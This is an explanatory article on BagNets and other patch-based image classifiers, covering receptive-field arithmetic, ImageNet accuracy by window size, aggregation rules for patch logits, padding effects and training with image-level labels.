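# BagNets and other patch-based image classifiers: how local evidence is summed and what the class maps show

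## Background: classifying images from local features

A patch-based image classifier assigns a photograph to a category by scoring many small square windows of it separately and then combining the scores into one prediction. In the simplest designs, the classifier averages the scores, so anyone can calculate how much each window contributed. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced the best-known example, BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*.

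Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of an angler holding up a large fish in front of greenish water, and it outputs the label "tench", the name of a freshwater fish. The label may depend on more than the fish's body. Anglers like to pose with their catch, so fingers and a green background appear with the fish in many photos, and a classifier can do well by relying on them. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often rely on the fingers. An attribution assigns each part of an image a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers can only estimate attributions for most image classifiers, but they can calculate them directly for a BagNet, at least down to the level of whole windows.

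### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this field, therefore has 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns these numbers into one score per category.

A convolutional network computes this function in layers. A unit in the first layer takes a small square of the image, say 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds the products and usually replaces a negative result with zero. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that respond to a vertical edge respond to it anywhere in the image. Each layer has many such sets of weights, and each later layer repeats the procedure on the outputs of the layer before it. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step until the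 scores fit a large collection of labelled photographs.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can influence it. In this example, the receptive field of a first-layer unit is 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer unit combines a 3 by 3 block of first-layer units, whose squares overlap, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. In the third layer it is 7 by 7. Networks speed up this growth by increasing the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring squares. If one layer places its squares two pixels apart instead of one, every later layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two. After a few dozen layers, several of them with a stride of two, a single unit can depend on the entire photograph.

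The final convolutional layer of the network outputs a coarse grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called a feature vector. In ResNet-50, the standard network from which BagNet derives, this vector has 2,048 entries. Global average pooling averages the feature vectors over all positions to give one vector $f$ for the whole image. A linear classification layer then computes a score, called the logit, for each class $c$. It multiplies each entry of $f$ by a weight specific to that class, sums the products and adds a constant: $S_c = w_c \cdot f + b_c$.

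Softmax turns logits, which can be any real number, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes: $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. With only three classes and logits of 5 for tench, 3 for goldfish and 1 for eel, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the goldfish logit falls to 1, the probability of tench rises to 96.5%, although the tench logit is unchanged. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to match a class, because a class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Attributions can also be computed for either logits or probabilities, and those for logits are easier to interpret because each concerns only one class.

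### ImageNet and its measures of accuracy

Most of the evidence about patch-based classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that served as the standard test of image classification. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that the annual competition used from 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Many of the classes are similar to one another, including 120 dog breeds.

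Each image has a single label, even if it shows several things. An image labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot tell which of the two the annotators meant. The competition therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring class, so it is never higher than top-5 accuracy.

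*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94%, just below the 5.1% of a human annotator who had trained on the validation images. The paper cautioned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. The human errors came mainly from confusing closely related classes, such as dog breeds, and from not knowing that the right class was on the list.

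### Bags of visual words

The idea of classifying an image from its small parts is older than deep networks and comes from text classification. A simple text classifier counts how often each word in a fixed dictionary occurs in a document and ignores word order, hence the name "bag of words". Images contain no ready-made words, so the designer first has to define them.

*Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, published in 2004 by Csurka, Dance and colleagues, classified images by counting their local features. A detector picked out patches around distinctive points of the image, such as corners. Each patch was converted to a local descriptor, a list of 128 numbers that records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid laid over the patch. The k-means algorithm then grouped descriptors from the training images by repeatedly assigning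 each one to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its group. The final centres are called visual words. The 1,776 photographs yielded around 640,000 patches, and the researchers chose a vocabulary of 1,000 words. To classify an image, their program matched each patch to the nearest visual word, counted the matches for each word, and passed the resulting histogram to a classifier.

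A visual word does not have to match anything a person could name. Csurka and colleagues said that their words do not have to correspond to eyes or car wheels, as long as the vocabulary supports good classification.

On a small problem with seven categories (faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books), naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, had an error rate of 28%. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, reduced the error to 15%. Its linear version, the most transparent because it only takes a weighted sum of the counts, did better than the quadratic and cubic versions on every category except cars.

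Later work changed how patches are chosen. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011), a survey of the method, describes two film frames of a woman running down a city street that a retrieval system failed to match. The detector had sampled nothing from about half of each frame because plain concrete has no distinctive points, though its plainness could have helped match the frames. Other experiments in the survey found that the number of patches matters most, and that enough random patches outperform those chosen by a detector. Patch-based networks score windows on a dense regular grid, including plain regions.

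### Why counts allow separate credit

An invented vocabulary of three visual words shows why a linear classifier's score is easy to break down by word. Real visual words have no names, but these are called "fish scales", "finger" and "feather". The table gives made-up counts for the angler's photograph and made-up weights for two classes, with the constant set to zero.

| Visual word | Count | Weight for tench | Contribution to tench | Weight for goldfinch | Contribution to goldfinch |
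| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fish scales | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Finger | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feather | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 11 | | 4.0 | | −0.3 |

Every finger patch adds 0.4 to the logit for tench, regardless of how many other fingers or patches of fish scales the photograph contains. Painting over one finger so that its patch no longer matches any word lowers the logit from 4.0 to 3.6, and painting over a second lowers it to 3.2. The fingers together account for 1.6 of the 4.0, and no other division of credit is consistent with the formula. Since each patch has a known location, marking its contribution at that spot on the photograph produces a map of the evidence for tench.

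In practice programs usually divide the counts by the total number of patches, so that a busy image does not get larger scores than a plain one. The tench logit is then 4.0 / 11, or about 0.36. This is the average, over all patches, of the weight of each patch's word. (Deleting a patch now changes the 11 as well, so the clean comparison is to replace a patch and keep the number fixed.)

The histogram discards the positions of the patches. If the photograph's eleven patches were shuffled, the counts and both logits would stay the same. The histogram therefore cannot distinguish fingers gripping a fish from fingers at the opposite edge of the picture, or a whole fish from scattered scales. O'Hara and Draper list relative scale and orientation among the losses too. The rival approach, which Zhang et al. (2007) describe as parts-and-shape models, explicitly models the spatial relations between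 parts. The spatial pyramid is a compromise that divides the image into quarters, and those into quarters again, and makes a histogram for each region. A linear classifier on these longer histograms would still score each patch separately, with a weight that depends on the region as well as the visual word.

At least in refined versions, the method handled more categories better than Csurka and colleagues expected. They wrote that with more categories, the appearance of unordered patches would not suffice and the method would need geometric information. But the winner of the 2011 ImageNet competition used Fisher vectors with linear classifiers. Fisher vectors record how the descriptors spread around each centre as well as how many there are. Russakovsky and colleagues give the winner's top-5 error as 25.8%, or about 74% top-5 accuracy, on 1,000 classes.

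### What whole-image networks changed

A year later a convolutional network with 60 million parameters won with an error of 16.4%, while the runner-up, which again used Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2%. By 2014 almost all entrants used convolutional networks. These networks were more accurate, but their scores do not split the way the tench logit does in the table.

According to Brendel and Bethge, the difficulty is that the effect of one part of the input on a unit inside the network depends on the state of many other parts. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 if a fish is present and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the same for a hand. Its output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If both are present, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2 although the output was only 1. The formula does not determine how to divide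 that 1 between the fish and the hand. One could assign half to each, or all of it to the fish. A deep network stacks many such units, with receptive fields that reach across the image.

Researchers have developed post-hoc methods, which compute attributions for trained networks that were not designed to be interpretable. Three of these methods are relevant to the comparison with patch-based classifiers.

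- Gradient saliency, from Simonyan and colleagues, marks each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to it, so that the brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most.
- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, adds up such derivatives along a straight path from a baseline, for example a black image, to the actual image, and thereby produces attributions that sum to the difference between the two scores.
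- Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights the maps of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map of, for instance, 14 by 14 cells.

Each method makes its own choice to fill the gap in the formula. Gradient saliency replaces the network with a linear function that matches it only near the given image. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline and a path. Its mathematical case is strong because several different sets of axioms single it out, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each of these results fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. Experiments must therefore test whether a map made this way is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually determined the output.

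A patch-based classifier avoids the choice by restricting the network. The designer limits the receptive field of every feature vector to a small window, applies the same linear layer to each window, and averages the results. A window's score replaces the visual word's weight in the table, and the image's logit is again an average of contributions that do not depend on one another. The classifier therefore cannot give a finger more weight because a fish lies outside the window, and it cannot use evidence that exists only in the arrangement of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge consider this a reasonable trade for many uses, just as people often accept a linear approximation because they can interpret it. However, the logit can be divided only between windows, because within each one a deep network still combines the pixels in the same entangled way as the fish and the hand above.

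## How a BagNet keeps each prediction to a small window

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 from which Brendel and Bethge removed most of the operations that combine neighbouring positions. ResNet-50 has an opening section followed by sixteen blocks, arranged in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. Each block applies three convolutions in sequence, then adds its own input to the result. A convolution's kernel is the square of positions it combines. The first convolution has a 1×1 kernel, so it mixes features by taking weighted sums of the numbers at a single position and uses nothing from neighbouring positions. The second is 3×3 and takes in the eight neighbours. The third is 1×1 again and outputs four times as many numbers as the second. Within each block, only the 3×3 convolution can widen the receptive field, and ResNet-50 has sixteen of these convolutions.

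BagNet-33 keeps the 3×3 convolution in the first block of each stage and puts a 1×1 convolution in its place in the other twelve blocks. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, describe this layout because they used BagNet-33 as one half of a classifier for a muscle disease. They also describe the changed opening. ResNet-50 starts with a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. BagNet-33 starts with a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 one. (The 1×1 convolution at the start is redundant. The notes to berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated implementation, point out that two linear layers with nothing between them amount to one, and the update drops it.)

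The last stage outputs 2,048 features for each window, and the linear layer scores the window directly from them. Brendel and Bethge write that a sparse projection could first assign windows to visual words, but they saw no benefit for interpretability.

### Receptive-field arithmetic

A short recurrence gives the window size:

new size = old size + (kernel − 1) × product of earlier strides

The calculation starts with a window one pixel wide. A kernel of width 3 adds two steps to that width, and the length of each step in pixels is the product of the earlier strides. A kernel of width 1 adds nothing, so the table below omits the 1×1 convolutions. The table is for BagNet-33 on a 224×224-pixel image without padding, meaning that no layer adds a border of zeros around its input.

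| Layer with a 3×3 kernel | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field (pixels) | Stride of this layer | Grid of positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening convolution | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 | 222 × 222 |
| Stage 1, first block | 1 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 2 | 110 × 110 |
| Stage 2, first block | 2 | 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 2 | 54 × 54 |
| Stage 3, first block | 4 | 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 | 2 | 26 × 26 |
| Stage 4, first block | 8 | 17 + 2 × 8 = 33 | 1 | 24 × 24 |

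The field sizes of the smaller models follow from the same table. BagNet-17 uses only 1×1 kernels in stage 4, so its field stays at 17 pixels. BagNet-9 uses only 1×1 kernels in stages 3 and 4, so its field stays at 9. The windows still lie 8 pixels apart, which gives a 26 × 26 grid for BagNet-17 and a 27 × 27 grid for BagNet-9. Neighbouring windows overlap by 1 pixel in BagNet-9, compared with 25 in BagNet-33.

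BagNet-33 needs both changes to ResNet-50 to limit its receptive field to 33 pixels. If it changed the opening and strides but kept all sixteen 3×3 convolutions, the field would be 177 pixels. If it kept one 3×3 convolution per stage but used ResNet-50's original opening and strides, the field would be 75 pixels.

The window size does not determine the number of windows, so how fine a BagNet's map is has to be checked for each implementation. If strides can only be 1 or 2 and are applied in the 3×3 layers, a field of 33 pixels requires a stride of 2 in each of the first three stages. The fourth stage can use either stride, because no later layer widens the field. With a stride of 1 there, the grid is 24 × 24, or 576 windows. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues report a 14 × 14 grid for their BagNet-33 branch, which is what a fourth stride of 2 and padding at every 3×3 layer would produce.

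The first of the 24 windows in a row covers pixels 1 to 33, the second covers 9 to 41, and the last covers 185 to 217. No window covers the last seven columns on the right or the last seven rows at the bottom, so without padding, those pixels cannot affect the prediction.

*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives a receptive field of 427 by 427 pixels for the original ResNet-50, and the recurrence gives the same figure. The 7×7 convolution and the pooling layer, each with a stride of 2, bring the field to 11 pixels. The three blocks of stage 1 add 8 pixels each, for a total of 35. The field reaches 91 pixels by the end of stage 2 and 267 by the end of stage 3, and the last three blocks add 32, 64 and 64. This calculation assumes that each stage's stride is in the 3×3 convolution of its first block. MMCV, a software library for computer vision, also offers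 a version with the stride in the preceding 1×1 convolution, which has a receptive field of 483 pixels. Both fields are far larger than a 224-pixel image.

These sizes are upper limits. In the notes to the released code, Brendel calls the number in a BagNet's name the *maximum* patch size that the network can integrate over. A trained BagNet-33 might classify some windows using only a few pixels in the middle. The architecture only guarantees that pixels outside a window have no influence on its logits. This is easy to test on a trained model, since changing anything outside the window should leave those logits exactly the same.

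The window also has a fixed size in pixels, whatever the size of the image. Djoumessi and colleagues worked with retinal scans of 496 by 496 pixels, on which the layout above would place a 58 × 58 grid of 33-pixel windows. Each window covers a much smaller share of the scan than it would of a 224-pixel image, and they note that the right window size may depend on the task and the resolution.

### Accuracy by window size

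Brendel and Bethge trained their models on ImageNet using the default script from the PyTorch software library, with few changes. They resized each photograph so that its shorter side measured 256 pixels, then cropped a random 224-pixel square. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusted the weights after each batch of 256 images. The step size started at 0.01 and fell by a factor of ten every 30 passes through the data. The training labels applied to whole images and did not indicate which windows contained the object.

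BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. A BagNet-17 window covers 0.6% of the image's area and a BagNet-33 window covers 2.2%.

The table compares berenslab's retrained models with AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose accuracies are converted from the error rates PyTorch lists. All figures are percentages for 224-pixel images.

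| Network | Share of image area in one window | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet-9 (v2) | 0.16 | 46.14 | 70.40 |
| BagNet-17 (v2) | 0.58 | 58.26 | 80.79 |
| BagNet-33 (v2) | 2.2 | 65.48 | 86.34 |
| AlexNet | whole image | 56.55 | 79.09 |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 76.15 | 92.87 |

Even with windows of 9 by 9 pixels, which hold little more than an edge or some texture, a BagNet ranks the correct label in its top five for 70% of images. The Fisher-vector system that won the 2011 ImageNet challenge reached about 74%. Widening the windows from 9 to 17 pixels adds 12 points of top-1 accuracy, and widening them from 17 to 33 adds another 7.

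BagNet-33 falls 10.7 points short of ResNet-50 on top-1 accuracy but only 6.5 on top-5. This may be because small windows are often enough to narrow the answer to a few similar classes, such as related dog breeds, while choosing among them more often requires a larger view. The accuracies alone cannot confirm this explanation.

Later measurements of the original BagNet-33's accuracy differ, partly because of numerical precision. According to berenslab, the released weights contain "dead" layers, whose weights are close to zero. Setting these weights to exactly zero leaves the output unchanged, but when the hardware calculates with fewer digits, rounding noise from the dead layers spreads through the network. The original BagNet-33 has a top-1 accuracy of 66.70% in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 64.23% in TF32 (a faster format that many recent graphics processors use) and 57.96% when parts of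 the calculation use 16 bits. The retrained model stays within 0.03 points of 65.5% in all three settings.

This matters for a comparison by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They measured accuracies of 64.21% for BagNet-33 and 76.12% for ResNet-50. To prepare for a test of attribution maps, they then trained both networks for another 30 passes on ImageNet, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the images. BagNet-33 gained 4.2 points, reaching 68.37%, while ResNet-50 gained only 0.8. Their starting figure for BagNet-33 is almost identical to berenslab's TF32 result, so the number format may well explain why it was so low. Measured from 66.70%, the gain would be 1.7 points.

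ResNet-50's 76% is an old baseline. PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* reports 80.86% for the same architecture with a newer training recipe. Comparing that number with BagNet-33's 65.5% would be unfair, because berenslab retrained its models with a recipe close to the 2019 one. How much a BagNet would gain from the newer recipe is an open question that a single training run could answer. berenslab's run took about 14 hours on eight graphics processors.

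Bosch (2021) presented a classifier designed to withstand adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image that an attacker alters to cause a wrong label. It uses a BagNet-type network to make a prediction for each of many small regions, then takes a majority vote. If the altered area touches only a few regions, it can change only a few votes. Bosch wanted this kind of guarantee together with fast inference and good accuracy on unaltered images.

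### Why a BagNet runs slower than ResNet-50

BagNets run more slowly than ResNet-50, even though replacing 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones removes calculations. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for each of the three BagNets and 570 for ResNet-50, on 224-pixel images in batches of 64. They attribute the difference to downsampling. ResNet-50 shrinks its grid early and repeatedly, whereas a BagNet has to keep a fine grid for its windows to stay small and close together.

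If the middle convolution of a block outputs $p$ numbers at each position, the 1×1 convolutions before and after it take $4p^2$ multiplications each per position. The middle one takes $9p^2$ if it is 3×3 and $p^2$ if it is 1×1. Replacing a 3×3 kernel with a 1×1 kernel therefore cuts the multiplications per position from $17p^2$ to $9p^2$, or roughly in half. But in the last stage BagNet-33 has 576 positions and ResNet-50 has 49, so a block there with only 1×1 convolutions takes about six times as many multiplications as its ResNet-50 counterpart. In the first three stages, where the grids differ less, the factor is about two.

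The window size hardly affects the speed because all three BagNets have the same strides and so nearly the same number of positions.

### Cropping the windows instead

A BagNet gives the same result on a whole image as it would on separately cropped patches, so the image doesn't have to be cut up to keep predictions local, as it would for an ordinary network. According to Brendel's notes, users should feed in the whole image because limiting the receptive field is equivalent to splitting the image into patches. With the layout above, a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels produces a grid that shrinks from 31 positions per side to 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. BagNet-33 therefore outputs exactly one set of logits, which match the logits for the same patch inside a larger image.

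Processing the whole image in one pass saves a lot of computation. The 576 windows of a 224-pixel image overlap so heavily that together they contain 627,264 pixels, 12.5 times as many as the image. A program that cropped each window and processed it separately would repeat most of its early calculations many times.

Cropping the input limits any network to a small window, because pixels outside the crop cannot affect the output. In *Look Closer*, a paper on detecting AI-generated images, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran complete, unmodified feature extractors, including ResNet-50 and Swin-T, on crops of 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking convolution kernels would not keep Swin-T local, because it is a transformer, a type of network in which a position can draw on distant positions as well as adjacent ones.

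The amount of computation depends on the number of crops. Zhang and colleagues spaced theirs 32 pixels apart and used at most 64 per image, and they caution that processing several crops is not necessarily faster than one pass over the whole image. On a 224-pixel image, that spacing would give 36 crops, which together would contain about three times as many pixels as the image. The map would be 6 × 6 cells, much coarser than BagNet-33's 24 × 24.

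Restricting a BagNet to small windows also weakens what it can do inside each window. In BagNet-33, only five convolutions combine neighbouring positions, and everything else works on one position at a time. A stronger network confined to the same windows of 33 × 33 pixels might classify them better. Brendel and Bethge therefore suggest using BagNets to find a lower bound on how well local evidence can solve a task. BagNet-33's result shows that windows of this size contain enough information for at least 87.6% top-5 accuracy, and possibly more.

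Neither method keeps patches fully separate during training. BagNets, like most convolutional networks, use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread over the current batch of training images. Each patch therefore slightly affects all the others in the batch, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their crops. After training, fixed constants replace the batch values, so patches no longer affect each other in this way. Preprocessing can also link patches. The released BagNets avoid this by subtracting the same three colour averages from every image. If a user instead adjusted each image by its own average brightness, every window would contain some information about the whole image, and calculating the receptive field would not reveal this.

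### What padding at the borders can leak

Most convolutional networks pad their layers with a frame of zeros, so that a 3×3 kernel can be centred on the outermost positions and the grid does not shrink. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) found that most, if not all, convolutional models trained with a fixed type of padding contain filters that respond to it.

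In a patch-based classifier that takes the whole image, such filters can respond differently to a window at the edge and one in the middle, so a window's score can depend on its location. The same patch of fish scales could get one score at the border and another at the centre. The zeros are the same for every image, so they add no information about the content of other windows, and the logit is still an exact average of separate window scores. But the classifier is no longer strictly a bag of features, because moving the patches around could change its output.

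When the photograph is cropped first, each crop gets its own border of zero padding, wherever it comes from in the photograph, so the padding doesn't reveal the crop's location. But the padding takes up a large part of the calculation. ResNet-50 reduces a 64-pixel crop to a final grid of 2 × 2, and a 3×3 kernel centred on any of those four cells covers four real values and five zeros.

The original BagNets avoid both effects by leaving padding out, but this leaves seven rows and columns unread. In v2, berenslab put padding back. If every 3×3 layer has a frame one cell wide, BagNet-33's grid on a 224-pixel image grows to 28 × 28, and the window in the top left corner has only 17 × 17 real pixels, about a quarter of its area. berenslab added padding partly to reduce false marks in the maps of photographs of the back of the eye, which show a bright disc on a black background that resembles zero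 padding. A network trained this way may have trouble telling the black background from the edge of the picture, but this is probably harmless for these photographs, since neither contains any of the eye.

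## Combining patch scores into one prediction

For a 224-pixel image, BagNet-33 computes 576 logits per class, one for each patch, and an aggregation rule combines them into a single logit. BagNets take the mean. Other patch-based classifiers average probabilities, count votes, take the maximum or learn a weight for each patch. The choice of rule can change the predicted label. It also determines whether one can state a patch's contribution without looking at the other patches.

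### Averaging before or after the classification layer

A standard ResNet-50 averages its feature vectors first and then applies the linear classification layer once, to the average. To produce a class evidence map, a network has to apply the layer to every window first and average afterwards. Both orders give the same logit. Let $f_i$ be the feature vector of window $i$ and $N$ the number of windows. Pooling first gives

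$$S_c = w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i\right) + b_c$$

The product of $w_c$ with a sum equals the sum of the products, so $w_c$ can move inside the sum. The constant can move inside too, because the average of $N$ copies of $b_c$ is $b_c$:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(w_c \cdot f_i + b_c\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^c$$

Here $z_i^c$ is the logit of window $i$ for class $c$, and the grid of these values is the class evidence map. Pooling the features before scoring gives the same result as scoring each window and then averaging. For example, suppose two windows have a single feature each, with values 3 and 1, and the classifier has a weight of 2 and a constant of −1. The average feature is 2, which scores 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Scored separately, the windows get 5 and 1, which also average to 3.

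Brendel and Bethge rely on this swap when they say that a BagNet shows exactly how local evidence adds up to a decision. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) omit the constant $b_c$ from the identity in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, so a map computed strictly from their version would average to $S_c - b_c$. Karjauv (2026) includes the constant in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*.

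The swap is a small change in code. A 1×1 convolution with 1,000 outputs replaces the ImageNet classification layer and applies the same 1,000 × 2,048 table of weights at every position of the grid. One pass then gives all 1,000 class evidence maps, each 24 × 24. Djoumessi and colleagues made this change to the BagNet they used because the original code would have required a separate pass for each patch. The change adds a moderate amount of computation, about 2.05 million multiplications per position, which is slightly less than one block of 1×1 convolutions in BagNet-33's last stage requires.

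If a nonlinear step follows the pooling, averaging the window features first no longer gives the same result as scoring each window and averaging the scores. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, f - 2)$ from the pooled feature $f$. For windows with features 3 and 1, the pooled value is 2 and the output is 0. Applying the unit to each window separately gives 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. With such a step, the effect of one window also depends on the others, as with the fish and the hand in a whole-image network.

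Small windows alone are therefore not enough to make a classifier's decisions easy to divide into contributions from each window. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a network by Oyallon and colleagues that extracts features from 14 by 14 pixel windows and passes them to a two-layer or ten-layer network. Its features are as local as a BagNet's, but the nonlinear network on top mixes them. Nonlinear layers before the pooling do not cause this problem as long as they work within one window, so the part of the network that scores a window can have any depth.

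With a linear rule, the effects of separate changes to an image, such as painting over each of the angler's fingers, add up as long as no window touches more than one changed region. As a result, Brendel and Bethge note, an image of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" under a linear bag-of-features model than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

### Different rules on the same four patches

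Suppose an image has four patches and two possible classes, A and B. The first patch is strong evidence for A, with logits of 4 for A and 0 for B. The other three are weak evidence for B, each with logits of 0 for A and 1 for B. In the table, $p_i^c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ computed from patch $i$ alone, and $a_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights sum to 1.

| Rule | Score for class c | A | B | Label |
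| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of logits | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^c$ | 1.0 | 0.75 | A |
| Mean of probabilities | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^c$ | 0.447 | 0.553 | B |
| Majority vote | share of patches with c as the top class | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |
| Maximum | $\max_i z_i^c$ | 4 | 1 | A |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | mean of the two largest $z_i^c$ | 2 | 1 | A |
| Attention-weighted mean | $\sum_i a_i z_i^c$ | $4a_1$ | $1 - a_1$ | A if $a_1$ > 0.2 |

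A patch has an exact contribution of its own whenever the combining rule adds up one number per patch and computes that number from the patch alone. This is true of the mean of logits, the mean of probabilities and the majority vote. If a classifier averages probabilities, its class-probability map averages to the prediction, which is not true of a BagNet. But a patch's contribution to one class then also depends on its logits for the other classes. A majority vote ignores the margin between logits, so a patch with logits of 1.01 and 1.00 counts as much as one with logits of 9 and 0.

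The maximum takes each class's score from a single patch, so the score is easy to trace, but it is hard to divide credit among the patches. If the image had two patches with logits of 4 for A, replacing either one would leave A's score at 4, and replacing both would lower it to 0. A map that marks only the winning patch would leave out the other. Top-k averages the k highest logits for each class, so it equals the maximum when k is 1 and the mean of logits when k is the number of patches. The selected patches' contributions add up exactly to the class score, but whether a patch is selected depends on the logits of the other patches.

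The mean of logits and the mean of probabilities disagree in the example because they are different kinds of average. Each patch's probability is $p_i^c = e^{z_i^c} / Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Exponentiating the mean logit turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{S_c} = \prod_i \left(e^{z_i^c}\right)^{1/N} = \prod_i \left(p_i^c\right)^{1/N} \times \prod_i Z_i^{1/N}$$

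The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. This leaves the geometric mean of the patch probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 across classes. In the example, the geometric means are 0.372 for A and 0.290 for B. Dividing 0.372 by their sum gives 0.562, the same probability for A as softmax of 1.0 and 0.75.

A geometric mean falls sharply when one of its factors is close to zero. The first patch gives B a probability of only 0.018, which outweighs three patches that each give B 0.731. In an arithmetic mean, no patch can shift the result by more than $1/N$. If the first patch's logit for A rose from 4 to 8, A's mean probability would rise only from 0.447 to 0.452, while its mean logit would double to 2.0. A BagNet can therefore respond to a few very clear windows, but a few extreme windows can also mislead it.

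The rule for combining scores also matters during training. Zhang and colleagues' detector of AI-generated images classifies separate crops. They compare two ways to compute the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. One averages the crops' logits and computes a single loss from that average, so crops with confident correct scores can offset poor ones. The other computes a loss for each crop and averages the losses. If the right label in the four-patch example is A, the standard cross-entropy loss is 0.58 with the first method and 0.99 with the second. The difference comes from the three patches that score higher for B.

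Zhang and colleagues compute a loss for each crop and average the probabilities only at the end. This works for detecting generated images, because every crop of a fully generated image is also generated. In object classification, however, a crop from a photograph of a tench may show only water, and a per-crop loss would penalise the model for reasonable answers other than "tench".

Switching to another combining rule after training can lower accuracy a lot. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) tested BagNet-17 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, as part of a defence against tampering. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% with logits, 87.9% with probabilities and 85.7% with votes. They attribute the drop mainly to BagNet's training on averaged logits. They also tested a ResNet-50 that classifies bands of the image and was trained with a different objective. Its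 accuracy on unaltered images barely changed with the rule, and the defence worked better with its probabilities than with its logits.

### One label for many patches

ImageNet labels a photograph "tench" without marking where the fish is. Learning from such labels is an example of multiple-instance learning, in which the training data consist of bags of instances and only the bags have labels. The photograph is the bag and its windows are the instances. Karjauv points out that a classifier with global average pooling and a linear layer is mathematically a multiple-instance learner whose aggregation rule is the mean. Treating the windows as independent instances is a simplification, since neighbouring windows share pixels.

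When logits are averaged over $N$ windows, training cannot single out the windows that contain the fish. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a window's logit for class $c$ is $(P_c - y_c)/N$, where $P_c$ is the predicted probability for the whole image and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. This derivative is the same for every window. If the network gives the correct class, "tench", a probability of 0.3, training pushes the tench logits of all 576 windows up equally, whether the windows show scales, fingers or water.

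Windows end up with different tench logits because of training on other images. Water also appears in photographs of ducks and boats, and training on those lowers the tench logit of windows that show water. After many images, windows get high tench logits if they show things that appear more often in tench photographs than elsewhere, including the anglers' fingers.

When the image score is the maximum over windows, only the highest-scoring window for each class receives a gradient. This suits tasks where one positive window is enough to make the image positive, but the window that scores highest early in training may not be the right one.

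The mean also dilutes the evidence for small objects. In a hypothetical photograph of a goldfinch in front of a lake, the bird fills 16 of BagNet-33's 576 windows. Each of these has a logit of 10 for "goldfinch" and 0 for "lakeside", while the other 560 have 0 for "goldfinch" and 0.5 for "lakeside". The mean logit is 160/576, or 0.28, for "goldfinch" and 280/576, or 0.49, for "lakeside", so the classifier predicts "lakeside". The bird would need to fill at least 28 windows, about 5% of the grid, for "goldfinch" to have the higher mean.

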